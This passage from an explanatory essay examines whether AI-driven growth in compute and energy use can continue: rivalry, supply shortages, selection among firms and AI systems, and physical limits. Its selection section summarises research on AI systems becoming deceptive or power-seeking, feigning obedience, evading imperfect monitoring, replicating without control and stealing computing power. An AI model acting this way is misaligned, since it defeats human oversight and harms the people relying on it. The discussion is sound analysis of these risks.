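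Records of what the chips are used for would help to separate these causes. Serving a paying customer is ordinary production, whereas training a model mainly to overtake a rival is closer to spending in a contest. The IEA says that running models now uses more energy than training them, which fits the demand explanation. But simple chat can't account for the planned capacity. Ten billion queries a day, at a high estimate of one watt-hour each, would take less than 1% of the electricity that data centres use today. The companies that publish their energy use per query have not said how they will divide their new capacity between training, agents, video and other work. McCandlish says that laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, which makes the effects of rivalry harder to measure.

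Another test would be to see how rivals respond when something unrelated to demand holds one company back, such as a refused building permit or a pause for safety reasons. Rivals that are mainly serving customers should build more, because some of that company's customers will come to them, while rivals that are mainly racing should spend less, as South and North do in the contest model when the other's bid falls far enough. Companies raising their spending at the same time would not be enough to show that they are racing, since they may all be reacting to the same news about demand.

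On present evidence, demand and expected profit could explain much of the rise without any race, and nobody has measured how much rivalry adds.

### Shortages of power and equipment

In the short term, shortages limit how fast the industry's total resource use can grow, however much rivals want to spend. One of the tightest limits is the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and the IEA cites estimates that production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. While supply is fixed, bidding changes the price of memory and each company's share of it, but not the total. High prices encourage manufacturers to build new factories, which take about two years to start production, so bidding today can raise the total later.

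Electricity supply is at least as slow to expand. Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines about five, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. In Texas, large users had asked to connect more than 230 gigawatts by January 2026, up from about 63 gigawatts in December 2024, while the state's record demand was 85 gigawatts. Most of the requests came from data centres, but developers will build only some of these projects and the share is uncertain, so the queue is poor evidence of how much electricity AI will use.

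Despite these delays, construction is rapid where power is available. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA is tracking 93 large AI sites, whose combined capacity grew from less than 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas power plants. To supply a data centre reliably, such a plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Trying to start sooner can therefore increase the equipment needed for the same amount of computing, though on-site plants may not always be faster, because developers also have to wait for turbines.

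The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to grow by an average of about 25% a year from 2025 to 2030, half the rate of 2025, and to somewhat more than triple over the period. It thinks growth after 2030 could exceed its central forecast as manufacturers and grid operators catch up with demand. In Ord's terms, most of these shortages limit the growth rate rather than set a ceiling.

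Political limits could last longer, because more factories would not remove them. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth $98 billion. China's president and other senior officials have warned against building too many data centres, and developers there have cancelled many projects. In Alberta, Canada, developers requested 16 gigawatts for data centres, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 gigawatts. Developers could still compete for shares of that capacity, but they could not increase the total while the cap lasted.

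## Selection for growth among firms and AI systems

Fast-growing firms can dominate an economy even if nobody wants them to. Suppose some parcel firms put nearly all their profit into vans and computers because their founders dislike paying dividends. These firms grow by 12% a year, while the rest pay their owners more and grow by 10%. No firm is trying to overtake the others, but the reinvesting firms make up a larger share of the industry every year. This is selection, the process by which types that grow or survive better make up a growing share of a population.

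The basic rule is that a type's share grows at the type's own growth rate minus the average growth rate of the whole population. If s is the share, g the type's growth rate and ḡ the average weighted by size, then

ds/dt = s(g − ḡ).

The ratio between the sizes of two types grows at the difference between their growth rates. Here the difference is 2% a year, so the ratio doubles about every 35 years (or every 38 if growth compounds annually instead of continuously). If the reinvesting firms start with 1% of the industry, they take about 230 years to reach half of it and another 230 to reach 99%.

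Meanwhile, the industry's average growth rate rises from just over 10% to almost 12%. As Harris (2026) explains in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the geneticist Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that selection without mutation raises average fitness, or reproductive success, as long as individuals differ in it, and raises it faster the more they differ. In the parcel industry, the average rises fastest when each type has half the market, and even then by only 0.01 percentage points a year. Selection can only spread growth rates that some firms already have, so once practically every firm grows at 12%, the average stays there until one finds a way to grow faster.

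Learning can work much faster than selection. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare ways a population can adjust to new conditions. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at first. If learning is effective enough, a population adapts sooner when individuals pass on what they learn, and sooner still when they also test several variants of themselves and keep the best. An AI-run parcel firm could do all of this. It might notice within a year that reinvesting firms were gaining customers, and start to reinvest too. Expansion would then spread much faster, but partly because firms had chosen it, not through selection alone.

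### Firms without workers or owners

Pueyo's thought experiment considers an extreme case of selection among firms. It assumes that engineers can give AI exactly the goals they intend, that superintelligent AI serves firms in markets that governments barely restrain, and that technology is so advanced that few technical limits remain. The outcome then depends on which firms grow fastest, whatever goals their programmers intended.

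Pueyo argues that growth depends mainly on retained earnings, the part of its income that a firm keeps:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes.

Suppose two firms each produce $100 million of goods a year with $250 million of equipment. Both pay $50 million in wages and $10 million in taxes, and lose $20 million to depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it wears out. One pays its owners $15 million and keeps $5 million, enough to grow by 2% a year. The other pays its owners nothing and keeps $20 million, enough to grow by 8%. By the selection rule, the ratio of the second firm's size to the first's doubles about every 12 years.

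Selection should therefore reduce every payment that a firm can avoid. AI-designed advertising and management could make people so addicted to consuming and working that they accept the minimum they need to survive. If machines can do the work for less, wages fall to zero. Pueyo does not assume that they can, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines need scarce minerals. Owners would do no better than workers, because firms that pay households would lose out to firms that belong to other firms or have no effective owner. AI would also replace senior managers.

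Firms would then have few human customers. They would sell mostly to one another; for example, a steelworks might sell steel to a robot factory and buy robots in return. Pueyo says that this investment would serve no purpose and would go on only because selection had favoured the fastest-growing firms.

Even so, he is unsure whether the economy as a whole would grow as fast as possible. If one firm cuts wages by $10 million, it has $10 million more to invest, but its workers have $10 million less to spend at other firms. If all firms do this, each saves on wages but also loses sales. The economy grows faster only if firms invest what they save, and a firm with falling sales may have little reason to invest.

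It is also doubtful that firms paying their owners nothing would grow fastest. New firms usually need outside money, and investors provide it because they expect to get more back. Even cash-rich AI companies have borrowed heavily. A firm that could never repay anyone would have to grow from its own earnings, so the argument fits established firms better than new ones.

Governments could also tax firms and give people the money. Pueyo doubts that this would last under competition. He compares people who live on the profits of AI-run firms to parasites, which persist in more capable hosts only by reproducing in great numbers. But as long as people control governments, they can change the rules that firms operate under, and parasites have no such power over their hosts.

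### Wild animals or livestock

Selection could also act on the AI systems themselves. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it would, and that it would favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine*.

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and multiply, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three conditions because many versions exist, some spread more widely than others, and new versions build on old ones. In nature, selection usually produces selfish creatures, since those that protect themselves and gather resources leave more offspring. Hendrycks expects the same of AI. Competition would push companies and governments to adopt the most effective systems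 and let them make more decisions. He thinks these systems would tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by morality.

Omohundro's chess robot gathers resources because it reasons that they would help it win. Selection can produce the same behavior without any such reasoning, because systems that happen to gather resources become common and the others disappear.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. People have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. The outcome of selection depends on who or what does the selecting. At present companies decide which AI systems to develop, copy and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

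AI development also differs from natural evolution in how traits spread and change. Companies borrow techniques from their rivals, so AI systems have no clearly separate family lines. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, without waiting for small random changes to add up.

Breeding can still produce dangerous results. Some breeders select dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Breeders may also fail to understand what they are producing. Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI developers, who can't fully explain how their systems work, to early plant breeders, whose potatoes were sometimes poisonous. A selfish AI might even pretend to be obedient so that its developers keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its pretence can't explain how selfishness arose. That is a fair point about selection, but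 developers would still have a dangerous system to deal with.

A more serious problem is that competition may limit what breeders can choose. A company that selects cautious AI might lose customers to one that selects ruthless AI. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power became safer even though companies competed. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. So markets can reward caution, at least when customers or regulators can tell careful companies from careless ones.

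The comparison with breeding is less reassuring about endless growth. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of the world's mammals. Cattle became so numerous because farmers bred more of them to meet demand for beef and milk, not because cattle were selfish. In the same way, perfectly obedient AI systems could use more and more chips and electricity because people kept ordering more work from them. Their obedience would make this growth easier to stop, but people would still need a reason to stop it.

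### Machines that make too many machines

Even well-meaning buyers may struggle to select the right AI. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Ely and Szentes model an economy in which machines use electricity to make consumer goods and new machines. Each machine lasts one round of production. Its AI decides how much of the output goes into new machines and copies its own software onto them. People are best off if each machine makes exactly one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods. But if a copying error creates an AI that makes slightly more than one replacement, its copies multiply faster than the other AIs.

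If buyers understand the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines with faulty AI. Firms then have no reason to give those machines enough electricity to multiply, and the good arrangement can last. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones spread until machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

Nearly perfect monitoring also fails. Suppose buyers can measure how many replacements a machine makes with an error of at most 0.1, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1. Normal machines, which make one replacement each, then give readings between 0.9 and 1.1. A machine that makes 1.01 replacements gives a reading above 1.1 only about once in 200 times. Even if buyers scrapped all the offspring of any machine with such a reading, these machines would still grow in number by about 0.5% a round and double every 140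 rounds. More precise measurements would catch them, but machines with a smaller deviation would still get through.

The proof depends on large measurement errors being rare. If an error of almost 0.1 were as likely as any other, one faulty machine in 20 would give a suspicious reading, and the scrapping would more than cancel the 1% advantage. Firms in the model can also withhold electricity, but nobody can correct the software, although real developers routinely do so. The model is better read as a warning about small, hard-to-detect faults than as a forecast.

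Growth ends even in the worst case, because Ely and Szentes assume a fixed supply of electricity. For example, suppose that H machines sharing 100 units of electricity produce 300H/(100 + H) units of output a round, and that a new machine takes one unit of output to make. People can consume the most, about 54 units a round, when there are 73 machines. After the faulty kind has taken over, there are 200 machines, and all their output goes into making 200 replacements, which leaves people with nothing to consume. Selection has nearly tripled the number of machines, but they use no more electricity than before and their number can rise no further.

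### AI systems that design their successors

AI systems that redesign themselves can change by more than small copying errors, so Harris models systems whose successors may be very different from them. In this model, people decide how much compute each system's successors receive, and a system's fitness is the amount of compute it is given.

Fitness does not necessarily rise in such a population. If every AI designs a slightly worse successor, fitness could fall towards zero. In the long run, a system's success depends on how well its descendants design their own successors. Suppose one AI starts with three successors and its line then grows 1.1-fold each generation, while another starts with one successor and its line grows 1.2-fold. The second line is smaller at first but becomes the larger one after 13 generations.

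Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level the population can reach if that level is finite and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, whose descendants are all identical to it. Locked copies preserve past successes even if later designs are bad. They also eventually make up almost the entire population, which then designs almost nothing new. If fitness has no upper limit, the average keeps reaching new highs, but large numbers of useless systems can keep reappearing.

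These results describe each type's share of the population. The number of systems that run depends on how much compute people can and will supply. The model does suggest how people could end up supplying too much. If AI systems can gain compute both by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge them, and the two effects add up, selection increases both usefulness and deception. Harris suggests allocating compute by objective tests instead of human judgement. Systems might still find ways to cheat on the tests, but skill at deceiving people would no longer help them.

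The model leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems, and AI systems in it cannot combine designs from different lines. The last omission is large because AI companies constantly borrow from one another.

### Selection without endless growth

Selection acts on relative success, so it works just as well in a shrinking economy. Suppose the reinvesting parcel firms shrink by 2% a year and the others by 4%. The difference is the same as before, so the reinvesting firms again go from 1% of the industry to half of it in about 230 years. By then, the whole industry has shrunk to about 1/5,000 of its original size.

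Forest trees show that a competition to grow can reach a limit. A tree needs to be tall mainly because its neighbours are. If every tree in a forest were half as tall, they would share the same sunlight and need much less wood. But a single short tree would stand in the shade, so selection has favoured tall trunks. Height is still limited, because each extra metre uses material and energy that the tree could put into leaves, roots or seeds. The tree also has to pull water up to its highest leaves, which takes about one atmosphere of extra tension for every ten metres. If the tension gets too high, air bubbles can break the column of water. The tallest known living tree, a Californian redwood, is about 116 metres tall, and most forests are far lower. Trees in a mature forest keep competing for light after the forest has stopped getting taller.

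The types that do best when there is room to expand may do badly near the carrying capacity, the largest population or economy that a given supply of resources can sustain. Suppose "fast" AI-run firms make a profit as long as electricity costs less than $100 a megawatt-hour. "Thrifty" firms expand more slowly because they spend more time making their software efficient, but they can pay up to $120. While electricity costs $50, the fast firms use a growing share of it. Once the supply can't increase further, their bids drive the price up to $100 and they stop growing. The thrifty firms can still expand at that price, so they push it higher and the fast firms shrink. Eventually the thrifty firms use all the electricity, but total use is no higher than before and no firm is growing.

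Holding on to a place can also matter more than growing quickly. A seedling has little chance beneath an established tree, and a new data centre can't use a grid connection that an older one occupies. Rapid early growth might still help a firm if it lets the firm claim the best places first, but the firm then has to defend them.

Selection can also favour endurance when conditions vary. In Lo and Zhao's basic model, conditions in each generation suit either behaviour A or behaviour B, and individuals with the wrong behaviour leave no offspring. Suppose A succeeds in 60% of generations, B succeeds in the other 40%, and each successful individual has three offspring. A family line whose members all choose A has the highest average growth, 1.8-fold a generation, but it dies out the first time conditions favour B. The line that grows fastest in the long run has 60% of its members choose A and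 40% choose B, and grows by about 53% a generation. Similarly, a firm that borrows as much as it can to expand may lead its industry for years and then go bankrupt in the first recession.

Pueyo also draws on the ecologist Ramon Margalef's description of how ecosystems mature. When an ecosystem reaches its environmental limits, it often stops producing more living matter, or produces less. Yet species that can process more information keep replacing those that process less. Maturing ecosystems also commonly use resources more efficiently and replace their organisms less often. Pueyo suggests that scarce materials could similarly limit the number of intelligent machines while the machines keep becoming more capable.

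He does not expect firms to settle into this pattern peacefully. If they keep maximising their growth with few laws to restrain them, he thinks extreme efficiency could lead to an extreme rebound effect and widespread ecological damage. The comparison with a mature ecosystem also requires a limit that nobody can escape, whereas Hanson's argument about space assumes there will always be new territory to expand into.

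### How well firms and AI systems fit the theory

How strongly selection acts depends on how well a population meets Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich stress that this is a matter of degree.

| Condition | Firms | AI systems that companies control | AI systems that copy themselves freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Policies, technology and size differ | Developers make most of the changes | Nearly exact copies vary little unless something changes them |
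| Copying | Firms expand, imitate others or buy them | Exact copies, but new versions borrow from rivals | Exact copies, if the system can get computers |
| Differential survival | Depends on profits, credit, regulation and luck | Depends on what companies and customers choose | Depends on which copies get and keep computers |

Selection for growth works poorly among firms because their traits aren't reliably copied. A parcel firm has no offspring, and a new chief executive can reverse its policies within weeks. With an advantage of two percentage points in annual growth, a type of firm would take 230 years to go from 1% of an industry to half of it, and few firms last that long. An advantage of 20 points would take only 23 years, but rivals would probably notice it and copy its cause much sooner. They might do so without adopting the fast growers' aims, which is the strategy-stealing assumption,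 so firms could all behave alike and still have different aims.

AI systems have the opposite weakness, since software is copied so exactly that copying alone produces hardly any variation. Developers make most changes, increasingly with help from AI. Boudry and Friederich think an AI in charge of its own improvement would also plan the changes, so its evolution might be at least as directed as selective breeding. Such an AI could still plan to expand, but it would do so because of its goals, for reasons like those Omohundro and Bostrom give.

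The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for computing time and money. Evolution would also require a source of new variation, which most computer viruses lack, so they multiply without evolving. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) examines several ways a language model could replicate and whether each would allow evolution. Offspring would have to inherit any changes, and selection would have to improve the model without destroying its ability to replicate. Selection also tends to use up the variation that further evolution needs.

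A capable model must also be able to pay for its copies, unless it can steal computing power. All 15 AI-run businesses in the Andon Labs trial lost money, so a system that relied on such businesses for income could not have paid for even one more copy.

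## Physical limits, and whether economic value can outgrow them

An AI system that could pay for its own copies would still need energy to run them, and a firm pushed to expand by rivalry or selection would need energy to do so. Energy is therefore a convenient measure of how long total growth could continue. The table lists the limits in Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation, which starts from 633 exajoules a year. The figures are theirs except in the first row, which applies their method to a smaller amount of warming.

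| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6°C | 520 | 208 | 42 |
| Energy use equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600 | 302 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C | 22,000 | 333 | 67 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion to new stars would have to outpace light | depends on the growth rate | 1,340 | 237 |

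Smith works for Blue Origin, a company that builds rockets, and the paper calls collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". But anyone can check the arithmetic. The Sun gives out about 12 × 10¹⁵ exajoules a year, or 19 trillion times present energy use. The natural logarithm of 19 trillion is 30.6. Dividing that by an annual growth rate of 0.03 gives 1,020 years, and dividing it by 0.15 gives 204. If growth compounds once a year instead of continuously, it would take about 1,035 or 219 years. Present energy use would have to double only 44 times to match the whole output of the Sun.

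The dates depend much less on the starting figure than on the growth rate, which Nachtrieb and Smith assume. If present use were a third higher, every date at 3% annual growth would come about ten years sooner. AI's energy use growing at 15% a year would reach each limit about 40 years later than the table shows, because AI still uses so little of the world's energy. Nachtrieb and Smith also list things that could slow AI's growth long before physical limits do, such as rising electricity prices and a shortage of training text.

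### Heat, sunlight and fuel on Earth

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Waste heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts, and the Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, model what would happen if waste heat kept growing. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so waste heat of Q watts per square metre would warm the surface by about

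288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1] degrees,

where 288 is the present average temperature in kelvins. Warming of 6 degrees takes about 20 watts per square metre, which is 520 times present use. Balbi and Lingam treat 6 degrees as a danger level because earlier simulations suggest that rapid warming on that scale could make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At about 42 degrees, the Earth could start to lose its oceans.

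The boiling point of water is therefore a very generous limit. Nachtrieb and Smith also date it slightly too late, because their result corresponds to a planet that starts at about −18°C, roughly the Earth's temperature without greenhouse gases. Starting from the actual 15°C halves the waste heat needed, but at 3% growth this shortens the time only from 333 years to 310. Large technical improvements change the dates just as little.

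Solar power adds less heat than fusion or fossil fuels, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel adds only the 30% of sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. With such panels, energy use could grow about 1,700-fold before the Earth warmed by 6 degrees, instead of 520-fold. At 3% annual growth, reaching that limit would take 40 years longer. Covering the whole planet with these panels would warm it by about 27 degrees.

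If energy use kept growing, the Earth would overheat before it ran out of fuel. At present rates of use, the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium could supply all its energy for about 1,000 years, or about 115 years if use grew by 3% a year. Fusion reactors could instead burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. The oceans hold enough for 25 billion years at present use, but growth of 3% a year would exhaust it in 680 years and growth of 15% in less than 150. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, fusion keeps supplying the Earth until the deuterium runs out in 2200, but their heat formula implies that the oceans would have boiled away decades earlier.

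### The Sun, the stars and the galaxies

These heat limits apply only to energy released on Earth. A data centre in orbit could radiate its heat into space and send only its results back to Earth. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and a main reason it gave was to move towards using the Sun's whole energy output. Capturing that output would take a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

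Once a civilisation used all the Sun's light, it could get more only from other stars, and distance would limit how fast it could reach them. For settlers who spread in every direction at the speed of light, the yearly growth rate is 3 divided by the number of years elapsed, as in the earlier example. The same holds at any constant speed v. If the stars supply ρ exajoules a year per cubic light-year, the settlers' yearly energy after t years is

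E = (4π/3) × ρ × v³ × t³.

The proportional growth rate of the settlers' energy supply, E, is (dE/dt)/E = 3/t, where t is the time since they began expanding. The speed of their ships and the density of stars cancel out, so faster ships give the settlers more energy at every date but the same percentage growth. After 1,000 years, that growth is 0.3% a year.

This rules out exponential growth at any rate, however low. Between the years 1,000 and 2,000, the settlers' energy grows eightfold. An economy growing at 0.3% a year would grow 20-fold in that time, and one growing at 3% would grow about ten-trillion-fold. The settlers' energy never stops growing, but each doubling takes 26% of the time that has already passed, so the next doubling takes 260 years after the first 1,000 years and 260,000 years after the first million.

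For the sphere's volume to grow exponentially at rate r, its radius would have to grow by r/3 a year. Its edge would have to move faster than light once the radius passed 3/r light-years, which is 100 light-years at 3% growth and only 20 at 15%. A sphere of 100 light-years' radius contains about 17,000 stars, and one of 20 light-years about 130. Nachtrieb and Smith describe this stage as the move to a galactic civilisation, but the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. At 15% growth, a civilisation would reach the light-speed limit 33 years after it had used up the Sun's output, with nearly all of the galaxy still out of reach.

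Even the cube rule overestimates growth over long distances, because stars are not spread evenly through space. The Milky Way's main disc is only about 1,000 light-years thick. Once settlers had filled it from top to bottom, they could expand only sideways, so their energy would grow with the square of time and their growth rate would fall to 2/t. After filling the galaxy, they would have to cross about 2.5 million light-years to reach the next large one.

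The accelerating expansion of the universe sets a final limit on growth, because nothing that leaves the Earth today can ever reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light-years away. Suppose 10 billion galaxies are within reach and each contains 100 billion stars like the Sun. Reaching the farthest would take billions of years, but even if distance were no obstacle, energy use growing at 3% a year would match their combined output in about 2,600 years.

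### Getting more computing from the same energy

AI companies want energy mainly for computing, so more efficient chips could let them expand without using more energy. But erasing information always releases some heat. The minimum, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume that one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. On that assumption, the limit would let chips do about three million times as many operations per joule as they do now.

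If chips keep improving by 30% to 40% a year, as they have recently, they would reach that limit in roughly 45 to 57 years. After that, more computing would require more energy. The three-millionfold gain would postpone each of the energy limits by about 500 years if computing grew by 3% a year, by about 100 years at 15%, and by 12 or 13 years at the recent 3.3-fold yearly growth of the world's AI chips.

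A computer that never erased information could use less energy than this, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasure. Nobody knows whether such reversible computing could work on a large scale, and quantum mechanics would still limit its speed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the best possible one-kilogram computer would be about 40 orders of magnitude more powerful than the computers of his day. If performance doubled every two years, computers would close that gap in about 250 years.

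Better software could get still more value from each unit of energy. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate, in what they call a rough research note, that it could make each operation about ten trillion times as useful. If AI software kept improving sixfold a year, as it has recently, that would take about 17 years. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, the time needed would change by only about four years.

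### Enough room for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that physical limits will eventually stop growth, but consider them too distant to block explosive growth this century. They put the chance that physical limits will prevent it at between 1% and 10%. They think computers on Earth could feasibly perform 10⁴⁰ operations a year, enough to run ten million AI workers for every person alive. People use only about 0.01% as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth, so even if each AI worker used as much energy as a person does today, there would be enough for 1,000 to 10,000 times as many workers as there are people now.

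The top of that range is not compatible with a habitable Earth. A 10,000-fold increase would take more energy than all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and even a 520-fold increase powered by fusion would warm it by 6 degrees. But growing 520-fold at 30% a year would take 24 years, easily long enough to count as explosive growth. So Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion still holds, but explosive growth on Earth would have to be brief if energy use rose in step with output.

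In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses American data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Physical output could double about once a year. Even much more expensive ore would barely slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. If energy use kept pace with output, waste heat would warm the Earth by 6 degrees after nine doublings, which would take 9 to 18 years. The estimate assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, but Binder expects new technology to make that assumption false within a few doublings.

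Industry could then move into space, but few people have studied how quickly this could happen. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an opinion essay by two of its researchers, quotes a prediction that within a year or two of taking over research, AI could develop spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. The essay objects that such forecasts consider how capable AI will become but rarely how hard the technology is to build. Even with a billion brilliant engineers, progress may have to wait until the necessary factories are built.

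The philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a published design for self-copying probes with a method for taking planets apart, and argued that people could be ready within decades to launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Binder designed a simple solar power system that robots could build, and found that it could double in size within weeks. According to the essay, this is the only public study of its kind that starts from explicit assumptions about AI.

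How soon a space industry could use the Sun's whole output depends on its doubling time. If it started with as much power as the world uses now, it would need 44 doublings, which would take less than four years at one doubling a month and 44 years at one a year. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* explains that an economy can't grow faster than its equipment can produce its own replacement, including all the inputs. Nobody has built a factory in space that can replace itself in this way, so there is no measured doubling time.

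### Economic growth on a fixed supply of energy

Once energy use stops growing, the economy could still grow if people got more value from each unit of energy. Some decoupling, in which economic value grows faster than energy and material use, has already happened. The physicist Murphy notes in *Limits to economic growth* that the energy used per dollar of output falls by about 1% a year. Energy use grows by about 2% a year, so output grows by about 3%. If energy use stayed flat and nothing else changed, output growth would fall to about 1% a year.

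Murphy doubts that efficiency could sustain even that. Electric motors already convert 80% to 90% of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Some past decoupling also came from moving industry elsewhere. Switzerland, for example, cut its energy use per unit of output partly by importing goods it had once made itself.

Services such as counselling or trade in art use few resources, however, and could make up a larger share of the economy. Murphy replies by supposing that half of all spending goes on food, energy and materials when their supply stops growing, while the economy as a whole keeps growing tenfold every century. The share spent on them would fall to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Murphy finds it absurd that essentials whose supply cannot grow would become almost free, since one person could afford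 to buy them all and then raise the price.

He concludes that physical resources' share of spending must stop falling at some point, and that the rest of the economy must then stop growing too. Once the supply of physical resources stops growing, the economy can at most double if their share can't fall below 25%. If the share can fall to 1%, the economy can grow 50-fold, which would take about 170 years at Murphy's growth rate.

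The economist Noah Smith points out on his blog, Noahpinion, that air is free even though it is essential and fixed in quantity. Anyone who tried to buy it all would drive up the price and probably lose money when reselling it. This is a good reply to the claim that one buyer could corner the market. But air is free because there is far more of it than people can breathe. In an economy at its energy limit, every unit of energy would have other possible uses.

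Hanson has a better objection. In Overcoming Bias' *Murphy on Growth Limits*, a post on his own blog, he agrees that growth must end but rejects Murphy's reasoning. He uses a standard formula in which people's wellbeing U depends on energy E and everything else N:

U = Eᵃ × N¹⁻ᵃ.

Suppose a is 0.1, so energy always takes 10% of income. If E stays fixed and N grows tenfold, U grows 7.9-fold. If N grows a hundredfold, U grows 63-fold. U keeps growing as long as N does, even though energy's share of income never falls. So even if essentials always take a minimum share of spending, it doesn't follow that the economy must stop growing.

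Hanson's formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else is exactly 1. If it is 0.5, as in the earlier example of automated and human tasks, wellbeing follows 1/U = 0.1/E + 0.9/N. With E fixed at 1, U can never rise more than tenfold, however large N becomes. By the time it has risen fivefold, energy takes half of all income. This is close to what Murphy expects, although scarcity raises energy's share of income rather than just stopping its fall. Whether growth can continue on fixed energy therefore depends on how well other things can replace energy in an economy far richer than today's, and there is no evidence about that yet.

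Murphy had first presented his case in a dialogue on the blog Do the Math, *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*. He also argued there that virtual goods couldn't replace physical ones for everybody, because some people would always prefer real flowers and real rain. Hanson and Smith both answer that growth doesn't require everyone to benefit. If half the population gains nothing and the other half's wellbeing grows by 3% a year, the average eventually grows by almost 3% as well.

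Part of the disagreement is about what counts as growth. Murphy accepts that life could keep improving on a steady supply of energy, but he calls such improvement "development" rather than growth. Most economists would count it as growth if it raised the value of what people buy.

### New products

People may want only so much of any one product, but they can invent new ones. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a medieval society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would probably find that extra horses add less and less to people's wellbeing, and might conclude that wealth could never make anyone much better off. They would have no way of knowing about books, antibiotics or telephones. In a later paper, Trammell argues that growth models without new products usually understate how much people gain from growth (abstract in Marginal Revolution's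 *Growth models and new goods*, 2023).

Steady invention is still not enough for exponential growth in wellbeing. Suppose each product can add at most one unit of wellbeing and inventors create one new product a year. With 100 products, the new one raises wellbeing by 1%, but with 1,000 it adds only 0.1%. The growth rate falls towards zero, as it does for the star settlers. If each product also takes at least one unit of energy to supply, an economy with 100 units can't supply more than 100 products at a time.

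Better designs avoid the second problem. A good song takes no more energy to play than a bad one, and a better recipe can use the same ingredients. Value could then grow forever on a fixed energy supply, but only if designs can keep improving by a constant percentage every year.

Official statistics might not settle whether that was happening. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real gross domestic product is a poor measure of prosperity when technology changes greatly. Technological progress could speed up enormously with little effect on measured growth. Statisticians measure growth by comparing each year with the one before at recent prices, so measured growth could also stay at 2% a year without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of products. This could happen if a fixed number of new products appeared each year, each expensive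 at first and then cheap and common.

### How much value an atom can carry

Hanson bases his own case against endless growth on how much value a fixed amount of matter could support, leaving energy aside. In *Limits To Growth*, on Overcoming Bias, he notes that the world economy doubles about every 15 years, which over 10,000 years would multiply it by about 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy, which light takes more than 10,000 years to cross, contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support as much value as 10¹⁴⁰ people enjoy today. Even at 3% a year, the economy would grow by a factor of 10¹²⁸, and each atom would have to support 10⁵⁸ economies the size of today's.

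In a 2009 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan replied that economics is about value, not matter. If people accepted virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, everyone could rule a simulated utopia, and growth in simulations could continue without more atoms. Caplan later added that someone whose every wish came true in virtual reality might have an infinitely higher standard of living than people today.

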